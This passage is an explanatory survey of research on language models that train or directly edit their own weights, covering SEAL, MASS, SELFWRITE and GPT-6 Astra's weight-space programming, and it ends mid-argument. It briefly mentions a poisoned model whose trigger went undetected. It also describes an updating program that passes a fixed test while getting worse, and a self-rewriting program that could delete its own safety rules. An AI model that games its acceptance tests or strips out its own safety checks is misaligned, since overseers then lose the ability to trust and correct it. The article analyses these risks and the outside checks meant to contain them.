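The Darwin Gödel Machine and the Huxley-Gödel Machine use a language model to rewrite code. In 2025 and 2026, several groups built systems in which a language model instead writes training data for itself or picks training settings, and an ordinary fine-tuning program then changes the model's weights.

The clearest example is SEAL, which *Self-Adapting Language Models* (Zweiger, Pari and colleagues, 2025) introduced. In SEAL, a model directs its own training by writing a "self-edit", which can contain notes on a text, a choice of training settings, or both. An inner loop trains a copy of the model on the self-edit, and an outer loop rewards the model for self-edits that improve the copy's scores.

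### From a passage to a test question

Suppose a passage reads: "The Harrow Point lighthouse opened in 1871. In 1904 its keeper, Ana Reis, replaced the oil lamp with an electric one." SEAL prompts the model to list implications of the passage. The model might write that the lighthouse burned oil for its first 33 years, that Ana Reis worked there in 1904, and that Harrow Point had electric light by 1905.

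A program puts each note on its own line and adds the original passage, which gives four short training texts. It trains a new rank-32 adapter on them at a learning rate of 0.001, one text at a time, going through the set ten times. After these 40 steps of gradient descent, the copy has the weights

θ′ = FineTune(θ, SE)

where θ stands for the original weights and SE for the self-edit. The program then asks the copy, without showing it the passage, who kept the lighthouse when it got electric light. GPT-4.1, a much larger model from OpenAI, checks the reply against the right answer, Ana Reis. The share of questions about the passage that the copy gets right is the score for the notes.

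In each round of the outer loop, the model writes five sets of notes for each of 50 passages. SEAL trains and tests a copy of the model three times per set, which makes 750 short training runs and takes about six hours on two processors. If the five sets for the lighthouse passage led to one, two, four, two and three right answers out of five, SEAL would keep the third. It then fine-tunes the original model on the 50 passages paired with their best notes, which makes the model more likely to write similar notes, and starts the next round with the updated model.

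The score depends on the weights θ in two ways, because they determine both which notes the model writes and how well it learns from them. SEAL's update takes account only of the first:

change in θ ∝ sum of r × (slope of log p(SE | C))

Here C is the passage, p(SE | C) is the probability that the model writes that self-edit, and r is 1 for a successful self-edit and 0 otherwise. With these rewards, the update is the same as ordinary fine-tuning on the successful notes. The outer loop therefore doesn't directly train the model to absorb notes more easily, whereas MAML does, by training the starting weights. Zweiger and colleagues also tried more elaborate reinforcement learning methods but found them unstable.

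### Learning facts

The main experiment used Qwen2.5-7B, an open model with 7 billion weights, and passages from SQuAD, a collection of short texts with questions written by people. After two rounds of the outer loop, Zweiger and colleagues tested the model on 200 other passages with 974 questions. The model learned these passages either one at a time, with a fresh copy of the model for each, or all together in a single training run.

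| Training text | One passage at a time | 200 passages together |
|---|---|---|
| None | 32.7% | 32.7% |
| Passage only | 33.5% | 32.2% |
| Passage and notes by the original model | 39.7% | 41.0% |
| Passage and notes by GPT-4.1 | 46.3% | 39.4% |
| Passage and notes by SEAL | 47.0% | 43.8% |

Training on the passage alone barely helped. Restating its content in several ways helped much more, and the outer loop added another 7.3 points in the first column. SEAL's lead over GPT-4.1 in that column is about seven questions, which could easily be chance, but matching the notes of a much larger model is still a good result. The lead is clearer when the model learns all 200 passages together.

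However, GPT-4.1 was given the same plain request for implications, and the wording of that request matters a lot. Zweiger and colleagues tried four other prompts and ran the outer loop on each.

| What the prompt asks for | Before the outer loop | After round 1 | After round 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Implications | 39.7% | 43.7% | 47.0% |
| A long list of implications | 49.3% | 52.4% | 51.8% |
| A very long list of implications | 45.0% | 51.5% | 52.1% |
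| Several rewritten versions of the passage | 49.4% | 55.3% | 55.6% |
| Questions and answers | 37.3% | 42.8% | 48.7% |

Asking the untrained model to rewrite the passage gave 49.4 percent, higher than SEAL's headline result of 47.0 percent. The outer loop still improved the results for every prompt, by 2.5 to 11.4 points, but most of the improvement for the two best prompts came in the first round.

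### Choosing training settings for puzzles

In the second experiment, the self-edit was a list of training settings. The tasks were ARC puzzles, in which the solver has to work out a rule from a few pairs of coloured grids. Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct, a model with 1 billion weights, chose whether to add rotated, flipped or resized copies of the examples, what learning rate to use and how many times to go through the data. The inner loop then used these settings to train a copy of the model on that puzzle's examples.

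Zweiger and colleagues used 11 puzzles for the outer loop and 8 others for testing, all selected because the model could solve them with good settings. The model made five attempts at each test puzzle. It solved none without training, succeeded in 8 of 40 attempts with settings it chose before the outer loop, and succeeded in 29 of 40 (72.5 percent) with settings it chose afterwards. With a single group of settings that people had tuned, it solved all the test puzzles. That perfect score partly reflects how the researchers selected the puzzles, but the experiment provides no evidence that the model found better settings than people had.

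### Forgetting, and why the gains do not compound

In these tests, SEAL discards the changed copy once it has answered the questions. Zweiger and colleagues also tried keeping the changes while the model learned passages one after another. After each of eight updates, they tested it on the passages it had already learned. Accuracy on the earlier passages gradually declined as the updates accumulated, though the model didn't collapse.

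The outer loop doesn't reward notes for preserving earlier knowledge. The inner loop's settings were also tuned for learning a single passage, by training on a handful of texts ten times. For the run with 200 passages together, the researchers went through the texts three times, in batches of eight. Training on all the passages together keeps the model from forgetting the old ones because it keeps revisiting them, but a model that learned a new passage each day would have to store all its notes and keep retraining on them. Transformer reports that AI companies similarly blend new training material with old to limit forgetting.

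SEAL throws the copies away, so the copy that learned about the lighthouse is never used to learn anything else. Only the outer loop's change persists, and it makes the model better at writing notes. In principle this could compound, since the improved model writes the candidates for the next round. In the main experiment, though, the first round added 4.0 points and the second 3.3, and Zweiger and colleagues report diminishing returns after that. In Pu and colleagues' terms, the outer loop improves how the model learns, but the procedure for making that improvement stays the same.

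### Letting the model design its own notes

People wrote all of SEAL's prompts. Cheong, Cong and colleagues (2026), in *Search over Self-Edit Strategies for LLM Adaptation*, instead had Qwen3-8B write the instructions for its notes and choose the training settings. In one version, the model also received an archive of the two best and two worst instructions so far. The archive initially held prompts from the SEAL experiments and their scores. Each of the five rounds again used 750 training runs, and the copies were again temporary. The table shows accuracy on 200 held-out passages.

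| Round | "Implications" prompt | "Rewrite" prompt | Own instructions | Own instructions with archive |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20.3% | 50.3% | 26.3% | 4.4% |
| 2 | 26.3% | 46.9% | 27.9% | 39.5% |
| 3 | 23.9% | 45.6% | 27.9% | 45.1% |
| 4 | 27.9% | 43.6% | 28.1% | 37.7% |
| 5 | 27.4% | 40.7% | 28.7% | 36.5% |

The model's own instructions never beat the best human prompt. The version with the archive started at 4.4 percent because the model picked a learning rate that was too high and badly damaged the copies. After the archive recorded similar failures, the model moved to safer settings, but then it stopped exploring. By the last round, its five proposed instructions were almost identical, and none had displaced the two best prompts that the researchers had put in the archive.

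The decline of the "rewrite" prompt is more worrying for repeated self-training, because the outer loop made the model worse at a task it initially did well. The model's rewritten passages also got shorter. Cheong and colleagues suggest that the selection favours short rewrites because they have fewer chances to distort a fact, and that the model gradually learns to leave facts out as a result.

Unlike SEAL, this experiment didn't add the original passage to the training texts. Cheong and colleagues think the passage may have kept SEAL stable, which would mean that part of SEAL's gain comes from seeing the passage again. Training on the passage alone added less than a point in SEAL, so it can't explain much of the gain by itself, but it may still correct errors in the notes. The two experiments also used different models, graders and selection rules, so comparing them doesn't isolate the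 cause.

### Systems that keep the updated model

In *Recursive Self-Improvement through Multi-Agent Self-Supervision*, Lee, Xu and colleagues (2026) kept the updated weights for two cycles. Their method, MASS, began with Qwen3.6-27B and eight research tasks in finance, robotics and pharmacy. For each task, the model writes a plan for a team of copies of itself, specifying what each copy does and reports back. It runs the plan, compares the result with the best one so far, and revises the plan.

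The model then carries out its best plan 18 times per task and ranks the results itself. A fixed fine-tuning program removes the plan from the prompt and trains an adapter on up to 15 of the best runs, so that the model learns to organize the work without being told how. MASS merges the adapter into the weights, and the new model writes the plans, does the work and judges the results in the next cycle.

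Two outside models, GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8, compared the results on three tasks that hadn't supplied training data. They preferred the first updated model to the original in 53.9 percent of comparisons and the second to the original in 69.9 percent. They also preferred the second to the first in 60.8 percent, so the gain didn't shrink from one cycle to the next. Scores rose on all four public research benchmarks, including from 1.58 to 2.40 on MLR-Bench, which tests open-ended machine-learning research. On Terminal-Bench 2.0, which tests work at a computer's command line, the score fell from 37.3 to 35.2 percent, about as much as scores vary between runs.

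Lee and colleagues also ran something close to the compounding test described in the first section. They had the original model carry out its own plans and plans written by the first updated model, with the same number of revisions for each. The updated model's plans won 64 percent of the comparisons, which is better evidence that the improver itself had improved than a rising score would be. But the updated model had trained on data from eight of the 12 tasks, so some of its advantage may come from having practised them. The experiment also tested plans, not changes to weights. An equivalent test for weights would have both models prepare training data for the same starting model and compare what it learns from each.

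Some of the gain seems to come from the model learning to do by default what it previously needed instructions to do. Without any plan in the prompt, the original model delegated work to copies of itself in 1 of 110 runs, the first updated model in 48 and the second in 87. A model that already delegates most of the time can gain less from learning to delegate, and two cycles are too few to show whether MASS would then improve it in other ways.

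*MetaRSI / RSI2* (2026) describes a system that lets a model choose from a limited set of training recipes, including which layers get adapters and which weights to train. A separate evaluation determines whether the resulting checkpoint is promoted, and the work a promoted checkpoint does supplies data for later rounds. Zhang and Li (2026), in *Recursive Self-Editing*, say that MetaRSI retrains from the base model. Both descriptions can be true if the promoted model produces the new data but each training run starts from the original weights. In that case, better data could lead to a better model, but the weight changes wouldn't accumulate.

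In *SIA* (2026), a program called the Feedback-Agent decides after each attempt whether to rewrite the code around gpt-oss-120b, an open model from OpenAI, or to train a rank-32 adapter for it by reinforcement learning. Lee and colleagues describe the Feedback-Agent as a separate model. If it is, training can make gpt-oss-120b better at its tasks without making the Feedback-Agent better at choosing the next change, so gains can accumulate without compounding.

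### What the model contributes

SEAL raised accuracy by 14.3 points, from 32.7 to 47.0 percent. As a rough breakdown, training on the passage contributed 0.8 points, adding notes from the untrained model 6.2, and the outer loop 7.3. Most of the gain therefore came from text the model wrote. But when people changed the prompt from "implications" to "rewrite", accuracy rose by 9.7 points without any outer loop, more than the gain from two rounds of training the note-taker. The notes rearranged facts from the passage without adding new ones.

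The fixed optimizer mattered more than its 0.8 points suggest, because it turned every note into a weight change. Zhang and Li point out that a fixed optimizer also makes the weight changes in MASS, MetaRSI and SIA, whereas in their own system the model constructs the change without gradients. Models that control the optimizer's settings haven't yet done better than people. In the puzzle experiment, the model's choices came close to a human's setting but didn't beat it, and in the experiment by Cheong and colleagues, one bad choice left the copies almost unable to answer.

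The outer loop also needs a way to tell good notes from bad ones, and SEAL used questions written by people. Zweiger and colleagues suggest that the model could write its own questions while the passage is still in its context. SEAL could then learn from any text, but a model that misread the passage could write a wrong note and a matching wrong question. Chen and colleagues found in their survey that self-improvement is strongest where something reliable, such as a proof checker, can verify the results, and weakest where a model judges its own results.

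MASS used the model's own judgments instead of graded questions. These agreed with the outside models' judgments 73 percent of the time at first, 91 percent after one cycle and 93 percent after two. This suggests that training on its own work also made the model a better judge, although the outside judges were language models too and may make some of the same mistakes. People still chose the research tasks, the fine-tuning recipe and the rule that the best 15 runs become training data, and none of these changed between cycles.

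## Language models that edit weights directly, without training

SEAL and MASS rely on a fixed fine-tuning program to change the weights. In November 2026, three groups reported experiments in which a language model chose the new weights itself, without gradients or an optimizer. A group at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) had a large model edit a much smaller one, Fan and colleagues had a model edit itself, and Zhang and Li had each edited model write the next edit.

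### GPT-6 Astra repairs a looping model

On 2 November 2026, Rikiya Takehi, Jayden Teoh, Alex Zhang and Omar Khattab of MIT published the blog post *Sparks of Weight-Space Programming*. *Can an LLM Actually Reason and Program about Neural Network's Weights* (2026) summarizes their definition of weight-space programming as a general-purpose language model directly reading and writing a network's weights, based on a plain-language description. The MIT researchers used GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI had released in September.

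Their most striking result involved Qwen3.5-0.8B, an open language model with about 800 million weights that tends to repeat itself. In an initial test, 85 of its 96 answers hit the limit of 32,768 tokens, according to the Chinese technology site ITHome. The researchers gave Astra practice math problems, a Python environment for reading and changing Qwen's weights, and up to 50 rounds of running the model. Astra traced the repetition to a signal that layers 15 and 19 write into the model's internal state, and weakened that signal by changing 131,072 weights, or 0.016 percent of the total. The successful session took about 20.3 hours, Inc. Russia reported.

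| Measure | Before the edit | After the edit |
|---|---|---|
| MATH-500, competition mathematics | 7.9% | 48.1% |
| GSM8K, school word problems | 13.8% | 67.1% |
| IFEval, following instructions | 21.0% | 62.3% |
| MATH-500 answers that ran out of tokens | 93% | 33.1% |

Most of the gain on MATH-500 came from answers that no longer ran out of tokens. The share of answers that finished rose by about 60 percentage points and the share that were correct rose by 40, so roughly two in three of the extra finished answers were correct. The small model could already solve many of these problems but got stuck before it gave an answer.

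The MIT group also tried Gemma 3 270M, which has 270 million weights and rarely loops. Its score on MATH-500 rose from 6.8 percent to at most 7.7 percent. *Как редактирование генов для нейронных сетей* (2026), an article on the Russian site iXBT, explains that Gemma's ordinary mistakes in arithmetic and algebra had no single local cause that a small edit could remove. According to ITHome, the researchers concluded that weight-space programming can remove obstacles to abilities a model already has but can't necessarily create abilities it lacks.

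Even the gain on Qwen depends on the sampling settings, which control how a model randomly picks each next token. Goworek, Hickey and colleagues (2026), in *Replicating and Extending Weight-Space Programming*, cite a critic, Pyke, who found that the gain shrinks sharply under other settings. Users can change these settings without editing the weights, so part of the gain may not have required an edit.

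### Weakening one direction in a matrix

A language model keeps a vector for each token, called the hidden state, and every layer adds to it through its output matrices. A direction in the space of hidden states can correspond to something about the text, such as whether an answer keeps returning to the same points. Weakening that direction in a layer's output matrices makes the layer add less of it to the hidden state.

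To find a direction, an editor can compare average hidden states. Suppose the hidden state has only two numbers, and that the average is (1, 1) for answers that finish and (4, 5) for answers that don't. The difference is (3, 4), which has length 5, and dividing by the length gives the direction u = (0.6, 0.8). The edit is then

W′ = W − α u(uᵀW)

where α is the fraction of the direction to remove. For the matrix from the first section, with rows (2, −1) and (0, 3), uᵀW is 0.6 × (2, −1) + 0.8 × (0, 3) = (1.2, 1.8). With α at 0.5, the edit subtracts 0.3 × (1.2, 1.8) from the top row and 0.4 × (1.2, 1.8) from the bottom row, which leaves (1.64, −1.54) and (−0.48, 2.28).

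Before the edit, the input (1, 2) produced (0, 6), which has a component of 0.6 × 0 + 0.8 × 6 = 4.8 along u. After the edit, it produces (−1.44, 4.08), which has a component of 2.4 along u. The part of the output at right angles to u stays the same. The edit has rank 1, so it fits in a very small adapter.

Fan and colleagues note that earlier researchers had used this operation but chose the behaviour, layers and strength themselves. In the November experiments, a language model chose them.

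### Writing a network as a program

The MIT group also had Astra write whole networks in a single reply, without running any code. One network, with 20,486 weights, scored 517 on a small version of the video game Breakout, compared with 25 for a network of the same design after 500 million steps of reinforcement learning. Goworek and colleagues, at the Alan Turing Institute, repeated the experiment three times and got scores of 514, 550 and 307. They consider the trained network a weak baseline because others have reported about 679 for a tuned version of the same training method. However, the scores may not be directly comparable.

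Astra was not simply recalling a network from its training data. The replicators asked it for networks to play two new versions of the game, one with left and right swapped and one upside down. These networks averaged 515, while Astra's network for the standard game scored almost nothing on either version.

Astra seems to work out a strategy first and then translate it into weights. Its network tracks the ball, predicts where it will land and moves the paddle there, using only 815 non-zero weights. Two language models independently translated the network into Python, and both programs chose the same move as the network in all 49,189 game positions the replicators tested. *Compiling Known Rules into Compact Neural Agents* (2026) reports a similar pattern on unpublished games, where the networks that language models wrote came close to the same models' Python programs but did not beat them.

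Writing weights works much less well when no simple program for the task exists. Goworek and colleagues asked Astra for a network that recognizes handwritten digits, without showing it any images. Its networks averaged 49.6 percent accuracy. Comparing each image with the average image of each digit gave 82.0 percent, and a trained network of the same design reached 96.7 percent. Nobody knows how to write a program for a better language model either, so this is a serious limit on writing one from scratch.

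An editor must also understand the network it is changing, and the results here are also mixed. In every attempt, Astra identified the game a small network played, and it did no better than chance when the replicators shuffled the weights. But it mostly relied on the first layer, where the positions of objects on the board are easy to see. Given the weights of small language models, in all 10 runs it picked out one that the researchers had poisoned during training, but it never found the trigger or described the malicious behaviour.

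### A model that edits itself

The models Astra edited were thousands of times smaller than Astra, as the Hindustan Times points out. Fan and colleagues tested whether a model could edit a network of its own size and ability. They gave Qwen3.5-27B, an open model with 27 billion weights, access to its own weights and asked it to improve at competition mathematics.

Each session begins with a diagnosis, in which the model answers 256 practice problems and receives the graded results. In each turn after that, it can run Python code that reads or changes its weights, run itself on practice problems, or read its own hidden states. Over the session, it can run itself up to 20 times and run code up to 200 times. The Python environment blocks gradients and optimizers. It also rejects edits that multiply a whole matrix by one number, which would act like a change in sampling settings.

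The changes affect only the test runs. The model doing the reasoning keeps its original weights throughout the session, so, unlike the self-referential networks described earlier, it can't damage its own ability to make further changes.

To judge an edit, the model can run a paired test, in which the original and edited versions answer the same problems with the same random seeds. For each problem i, the test computes d_i, the share of answers the edited version gets right minus the share the original gets right. The estimated gain is the average of these differences:

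gain = (d_1 + d_2 + … + d_m)/m

Testing both versions on the same problems prevents a run of easy ones from favouring either. The spread of the differences gives the standard error, a measure of how uncertain the average is. With differences of 0.5, 0 and 0.25 on three problems, the average gain is 25 percentage points, but the standard error is about 14 points, so three problems are far too few for a reliable estimate.

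In the model's first session, answers could run to 16,384 tokens, so testing was slow, and the model used only 7 of its 20 runs. It found that a looping answer returned to almost exactly the same hidden state every 32 tokens, and it tried removing the corresponding direction from ten matrices. The edit helped on ten looping problems the model had picked but not on a broader set of thirty, so the model withdrew it.

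For a second session, Fan and colleagues capped answers at 4,096 tokens, which allowed many more tests. In the diagnosis, 80.5 percent of answers ran out of tokens, but 96 percent of those that finished were right. The model first edited late layers, where finished and unfinished answers differed most, and performed worse. It then compared 20 finished and 20 unfinished answers at layer 8 and removed 5 percent of the direction between them. Its accuracy on 39 practice problems rose from 22.4 to 29.6 percent.

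The researchers tested this edit on 490 held-out problems, with eight answers to each and the full limit of 16,384 tokens. Accuracy rose from 57.2 to 58.3 percent. To check whether the gain could be luck, they randomly flipped the signs of the 490 per-problem differences in accuracy 100,000 times, since each difference would be equally likely to favour either version if the edit had no effect. About 4 percent of the trials produced a gain at least as large, so the result is only just statistically significant by the usual standard.

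### Eight sessions and five withdrawals

Fan and colleagues then ran eight more sessions with a changed procedure. The model could compare up to four edits at once. When it chose one, the researchers' software tested that edit on 256 reserved practice problems, and the model decided whether to submit or withdraw it. The original model scored 57.2 percent on the same 490 held-out problems.

| Session | Edit | Gain on reserved problems | Held-out accuracy |
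|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Add 3.0 to the time-step bias in 7 layers | 2.5 points | 57.8% |
| 2 | Subtract five times one direction in layer 63 | 6.6 points | 61.3% |
| 3, 4 and 7 | None kept | None | Withdrawn |
| 5 and 6 | Adjust decay rates in one layer or nine | 0.2 points | Withdrawn |
| 8 | Add 0.5 to the time-step bias in 48 layers | 2.5 points | 63.8% |

The gains in sessions 2 and 8 are far too large to be due to chance, but the gain in session 1 could easily be due to chance. Sessions 1 and 8 had the same gain on the reserved problems but very different results afterwards. One likely reason is that the reserved problems used the shorter limit of 4,096 tokens.

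The best edit was also the simplest. It raised the time-step bias by the same amount in all 48 of the model's Gated DeltaNet layers. This bias helps control the layers' fast weights. According to the model's own explanation, raising it makes the layers forget faster, so long reasoning gets stuck less often. The edit in session 2 is odder. It subtracts five times the component along a direction, which reverses that component and makes it four times as strong. In the small example above, the component of 4.8 would become −19.2.

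As Fan and colleagues report, the accuracy of the model in use only rose over the eight sessions, but this depended on the order of the sessions. Each session started from the original weights, and each submitted edit replaced the previous one, so the sessions were eight separate attempts at one round of self-improvement. If the three successful sessions had happened in reverse order, accuracy would have gone from 63.8 to 61.3 to 57.8 percent. The model's check compares an edit with the original model, not with the best version so far, so nothing would have prevented the decline.

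### Repairing a damaged copy

A failed edit could mean that the model is bad at editing or that its fault has no local cause. To tell which, Fan and colleagues deliberately damaged a copy of the model by overwriting eight rows of one output matrix in layer 30 with random numbers 200 times as spread out as the matrix's normal weights. The copy then solved none of the test problems. Weaker damage, at 20 or 60 times the spread, had little effect.

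The undamaged model received the copy and was told only that some of its values were corrupted. After several failed guesses, it compared the largest weight in each of many output matrices with the median weight. The ratio was 1,397 in the damaged matrix and at most 162 in the others. It then clipped every weight above 15 times the median, in that matrix and in 19 others from the early layers.

| Version of the model | Accuracy on 200 held-out problems |
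|---|---|
| Undamaged | 58.5% |
| Damaged | 0% |
| Damaged, with the model's full repair | 33.0% |
| Damaged, with only layer 30 clipped | 55.0% |
| Damaged, with only the other 19 matrices clipped | 0.5% |

The model found the right matrix, but its unnecessary changes to the others lowered accuracy by 22 points. The repair also worked on tasks that had not been used to make it. On six sets of image problems, accuracy rose from 7.3 to 70.2 percent, compared with 84.3 percent for the undamaged model.

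The repair made the values in the eight rows small enough not to disrupt the rest of the network, but they have almost no relation to the original weights. The largest fell from 10.1 to 0.108, while the largest original value was 0.071. The network evidently works well without those eight rows, so the model only had to find the noise and reduce it. This is real diagnosis, although the researchers chose a fault with a single, very visible cause.

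### The smaller models

Fan and colleagues gave the same tasks to smaller models in the Qwen3.5 family, with 2, 4 and 9 billion weights. The table compares one session of each kind per size, with the same limit of 16,384 tokens.

| Weights | Editing itself | Repairing a damaged copy |
|---|---|---|
| 2 billion | No edit | No edit |
| 4 billion | Withdrew its edits | 0% to 0% |
| 9 billion | 47.5% to 0% | 0% to 0% |
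| 27 billion | Withdrew its edit | 0% to 33.0% |

Nine in ten code runs by the 2-billion-weight model failed, and it said it was a text model with no weights it could edit. The 4-billion-weight model added random noise to its weights and tested the result 17 times. The edited version solved no problems in any test, but the model kept adding edits until almost the end of the session. The 9-billion-weight model also used noise, and it tested its edits only on problems it already failed, so the tests couldn't reveal any harm. It submitted an edit that garbled its answers.

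The noise in the model's first proposal had a typical size of 0.01. In most of the output matrices of the small networks inside its layers, the weights have a spread of at most 0.0124, so the noise was probably about as large as the weights.

The researchers conclude that the ability to rewrite oneself emerges with scale. The repair task supports this, since only the largest model succeeded. The evidence from self-editing is weaker, because the largest model also failed to improve itself at the token limit all the models shared. It succeeded only with a shorter limit, which was never tried with the others, and it had many more sessions than the smaller models. Still, the largest model dropped edits that tested badly, while the smaller ones mostly ignored bad results or never ran a useful test.

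### SELFWRITE: each version edits the next

The sessions by Fan and colleagues always return to the original weights, but Zhang and Li kept the changes. Their system, SELFWRITE, started with Qwen3.8-27B and ran for five rounds, called generations. In each generation, the current model answers 500 new practice problems four times each, reads its right and wrong answers, and inspects its weights and hidden states. It then writes a program that builds a low-rank edit to its weights.

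Eight independent sessions each produce one candidate edit. Its change to any matrix can have rank at most 64 and a Frobenius norm at most a tenth of the matrix's. The system tests all eight candidates on a gate set, a fixed group of 500 problems that the editor can't read, and compares their scores with the current model's. If the best candidate scores higher, the system adds its edit to the weights, and the new model writes the next round of edits. Otherwise, the system keeps the current model.

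| Generation | Gain on the gate set | Accuracy on the gate set |
|---|---|---|
| Original model | None | 73.95% |
| 1 | 1.2 points | 75.15% |
| 2 | 0.5 points | 75.65% |
| 3 | 0.1 points | 75.75% |
| 4 | 0.7 points | 76.45% |
| 5 | 0 points | 76.45% |

The gains are very small. With 500 problems and four answers each, a gain of 0.1 points is two more right answers out of 2,000. On 500 problems not used for selection, accuracy rose 1.45 points, from 76.30 to 77.75 percent, which is 29 more right answers. The gain on the gate set was 2.50 points, and some of the difference is probably due to selection. Even if none of the eight candidates were real improvements and each had an even chance of scoring above the current model, at least one would do so in 255 of every 256 generations.

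Selection by luck would also tend to produce shrinking gains, because each new candidate has to beat a score that includes its predecessor's luck. The held-out result avoids this bias but is also uncertain. For comparison, the 95 percent interval for the first of Fan and colleagues' eight sessions was plus or minus 1.4 points, even with twice as many answers per problem. Zhang and Li report no interval for their held-out gain, so it may be real but could also be mostly chance.

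They argue that the edited model remains an effective editor, citing the gain of 0.7 points in the fourth generation. But a rising score alone doesn't show that the gains compound. Later editors could also read the best earlier programs and the results of every previous attempt, an advantage that didn't come from their weights.

### Removing an obstacle and adding an ability

An edit can raise a score by removing an obstacle, such as repetitive looping that stops a model from giving answers it could otherwise find. It can also add an ability, so that the model solves problems it previously couldn't solve in any number of attempts. Fan and colleagues report how many answers ran out of tokens, so we can check which happened. Unfinished answers count as wrong, so the accuracy of finished answers is the share of right answers divided by the share of finished ones.

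| Version | Answers that finished | Answers that were right | Right answers among finished ones |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 66.4% | 57.2% | 86% |
| After the edit in session 2 | 71.2% | 61.3% | 86% |
| After the edit in session 8 | 73.9% | 63.8% | 86% |

Almost the entire gain came from finishing more answers. If the extra answers were to harder problems, the constant 86 percent accuracy on finished answers could hide a small improvement in reasoning, but the simplest explanation is that the edits removed an obstacle to finishing. The repair of the damaged copy and the edit of the smaller Qwen model fit the same pattern. In the smaller model, even the score for following instructions tripled.

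Removing obstacles with an edit is useful because it can produce more right answers without adding computation to each one. But if every answer finished and the accuracy on finished answers stayed at 86 percent, the model would score only 86 percent. In practice it would probably score less, because the unfinished answers are likely to be to harder problems. Going further would require better reasoning.

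These edits also add little new information to the model. The edit in session 8 can be described in one sentence, so, like the short descriptions that hypernetworks receive, it couldn't have supplied many facts the model lacked. A direction computed from the model's own hidden states depends mostly on what the model already contains, although the graded answers provide some outside information.

SELFWRITE offers the only hint of a new ability. After the edits, the model solved 424 held-out problems in at least one of four attempts, up from 413 (84.8 percent, up from 82.6). Zhang and Li take this to mean that the edited model solves problems the original missed. However, four attempts are too few to show that a problem was beyond the original model. A model with a one-in-five chance of solving a problem on each attempt would fail all four 41 percent of the time. The paper also doesn't report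 how many answers ran out of tokens before and after the edits, so fewer unfinished answers could explain this gain too.

Removing an obstacle could still lead to compounding gains if the same obstacle made the model a worse editor. A model that gets stuck less often might write better code and use its sessions more effectively. For the gains to keep compounding, its successor would have to find another such obstacle.

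### The missing controls

Neither self-editing paper compares how well an edited model and the original model write edits. Fan and colleagues never used an edited model to run a session and leave further rounds to future work. Zhang and Li did use edited models as editors, but they didn't have the original model write edits for the later versions. The comparison would be straightforward. In the fourth generation, for example, the original model and the current one could each write eight candidate edits to the current weights, given the same history and number of attempts. Lee and colleagues made a similar comparison for the plans in MASS.

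Neither paper tests random edits of a matching size. *Can an LLM Actually Reason and Program about Neural Network's Weights* warns that an edit which improves a benchmark may come from search rather than understanding. An editor can succeed by trying many changes and keeping the best, without knowing why they work. Researchers could measure how much the model's reasoning contributes by giving a simple program the same number of tests and having it adjust biases or weaken directions at random. For SELFWRITE, they could put random low-rank edits through the same gate set. The smaller models' failures show that large amounts of noise destroy a network, but not how well small, carefully selected random changes would work.

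The two papers contain only one ablation, a test that removes parts of a method to see which ones matter. It compares the clipped matrices in the damaged copy and shows that the model had identified the true cause. Zhang and Li report no ablations, so it is unclear whether SELFWRITE's gains depend on the model reading its own answers, its access to earlier programs, or just choosing the best of eight candidates.

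### The case for better tools and larger models

Fan and colleagues argue that the separation between training a model and using it is "a limit of our tools, not a property of intelligence". Training needs gradients, an optimizer and its own pipeline, whereas an editing session needs little more than what it takes to run the model. The sessions that produced their largest gains each took a few hours on one graphics processor. They imagine a deployed model that collects its failures, edits its own weights between tasks, and undoes any change that doesn't work. They suggest that robots may benefit most, since robots often encounter situations unlike those they were trained on.

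Their results give some support to the claim about tools, because the same model withdrew its edit when tests were slow and succeeded when they were faster. The researchers expect that more test runs per session would let it check more directions on more problems. Zhang and Li note that most of their computation goes into generating and grading answers, so more efficient ways of running models would reduce the computation needed for editing. They also want to allow edits beyond low-rank changes and run more generations. These are reasonable next steps, because a process with such small gains needs accurate tests that take little computation.

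The case for scale rests partly on the comparison of four model sizes, and the history of weight-writing also supports it. Goworek and colleagues found that the models they tested from late 2025 mostly couldn't read weights or write working networks. By July 2026, the best models read weights well but wrote weak networks, and in September Astra wrote strong ones. They suspect that the improvement came from further training, such as reinforcement learning on coding tasks, rather than from larger base models. The Hindustan Times quotes Fazl Barez, an AI researcher at Oxford, who is more cautious and thinks Astra's abilities probably emerged because it had learned from people's earlier experiments. Either way, models could get better at editing weights without anyone deliberately building them to do so.

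But a larger model that edits itself also has a larger network to understand. Astra got its strongest results on networks far smaller than itself, and *WeightBench* (2026), a benchmark for weight-space programming, concludes that current models still lack the precision to fix large language models without serious side effects. Fan and colleagues' 27-billion-weight model shows that an editor can improve a network of its own size when the fault is as conspicuous as running out of tokens. No experiment has yet shown that larger models can edit themselves as easily as smaller ones can once such faults are fixed.

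Both teams keep a check outside the model. Zhang and Li store every accepted edit as a short program that people can read and reverse, and they never use the model's own judgement to decide whether to accept an edit. Fan and colleagues recommend testing each new version for safety as well as accuracy, then having a person confirm it before anyone uses it.

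## General arguments about how far self-modification can go

Most of the systems described so far stopped improving for reasons particular to their design, such as tasks that were too small or a model that stayed frozen. Some arguments, however, apply to any system that changes itself, including systems nobody has built.

### Whether a fixed part limits improvement

Some part of a self-modifying system usually stays the same. Irie and colleagues' matrix always follows the same update formula, and SELFWRITE can't alter its gate. But a fixed part may not limit how far the system can change.

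A fixed part need not limit how far a system can modify itself. A processor has a fixed set of instructions, yet it can run any program that fits in its memory, including programs written decades after it was designed. Similarly, the fixed part of a self-modifying system can be a small procedure that runs whatever improver the system currently has. In their paper on introspection, Zhang and colleagues prove a version of this for programs that contain a full description of themselves. Any such program can become any other program through some finite series of self-changes, and these can alter every part of the original, including the part that makes the changes.

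Their proof, however, uses a program that accepts every change and tries all possible strings of code in order of length until it reaches the right one. For a string of 1,000 bits, that takes about 2¹⁰⁰⁰ steps or more. So a system with a fixed part may still be able to reach any program, but how soon it finds a good one depends on how it proposes changes and which ones it keeps.

A fixed acceptance test sets a limit on self-modification if it has a top score. Below that score, an update can pass the test and still make the program worse. Moser and colleagues describe a program that solves every task it receives, but always just after the time limit, so its score is 0. There are ten tasks, and each update makes the program solve one instantly and give up on another. After five updates, all of which passed the test, its score has risen to 5, but it can solve only five of the ten tasks. They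 suggest occasionally rerunning the tasks with a longer time limit, which would reveal the loss.

Letting the system rewrite its own test wouldn't help. Zhang and colleagues show that a program with that freedom can also remove any safety rule in its own code, so a rule that must always hold has to be stored where the program can't change it. I find the regress argument weak evidence about how far a system can go, but it is a good reason to choose the fixed test carefully.

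### Information and ability

A standard result in information theory, the data processing inequality, appears to set a firmer limit. Let X be the facts about the world, Y a model's weights and stored data, and Z the new weights that the model computes from Y alone. Then

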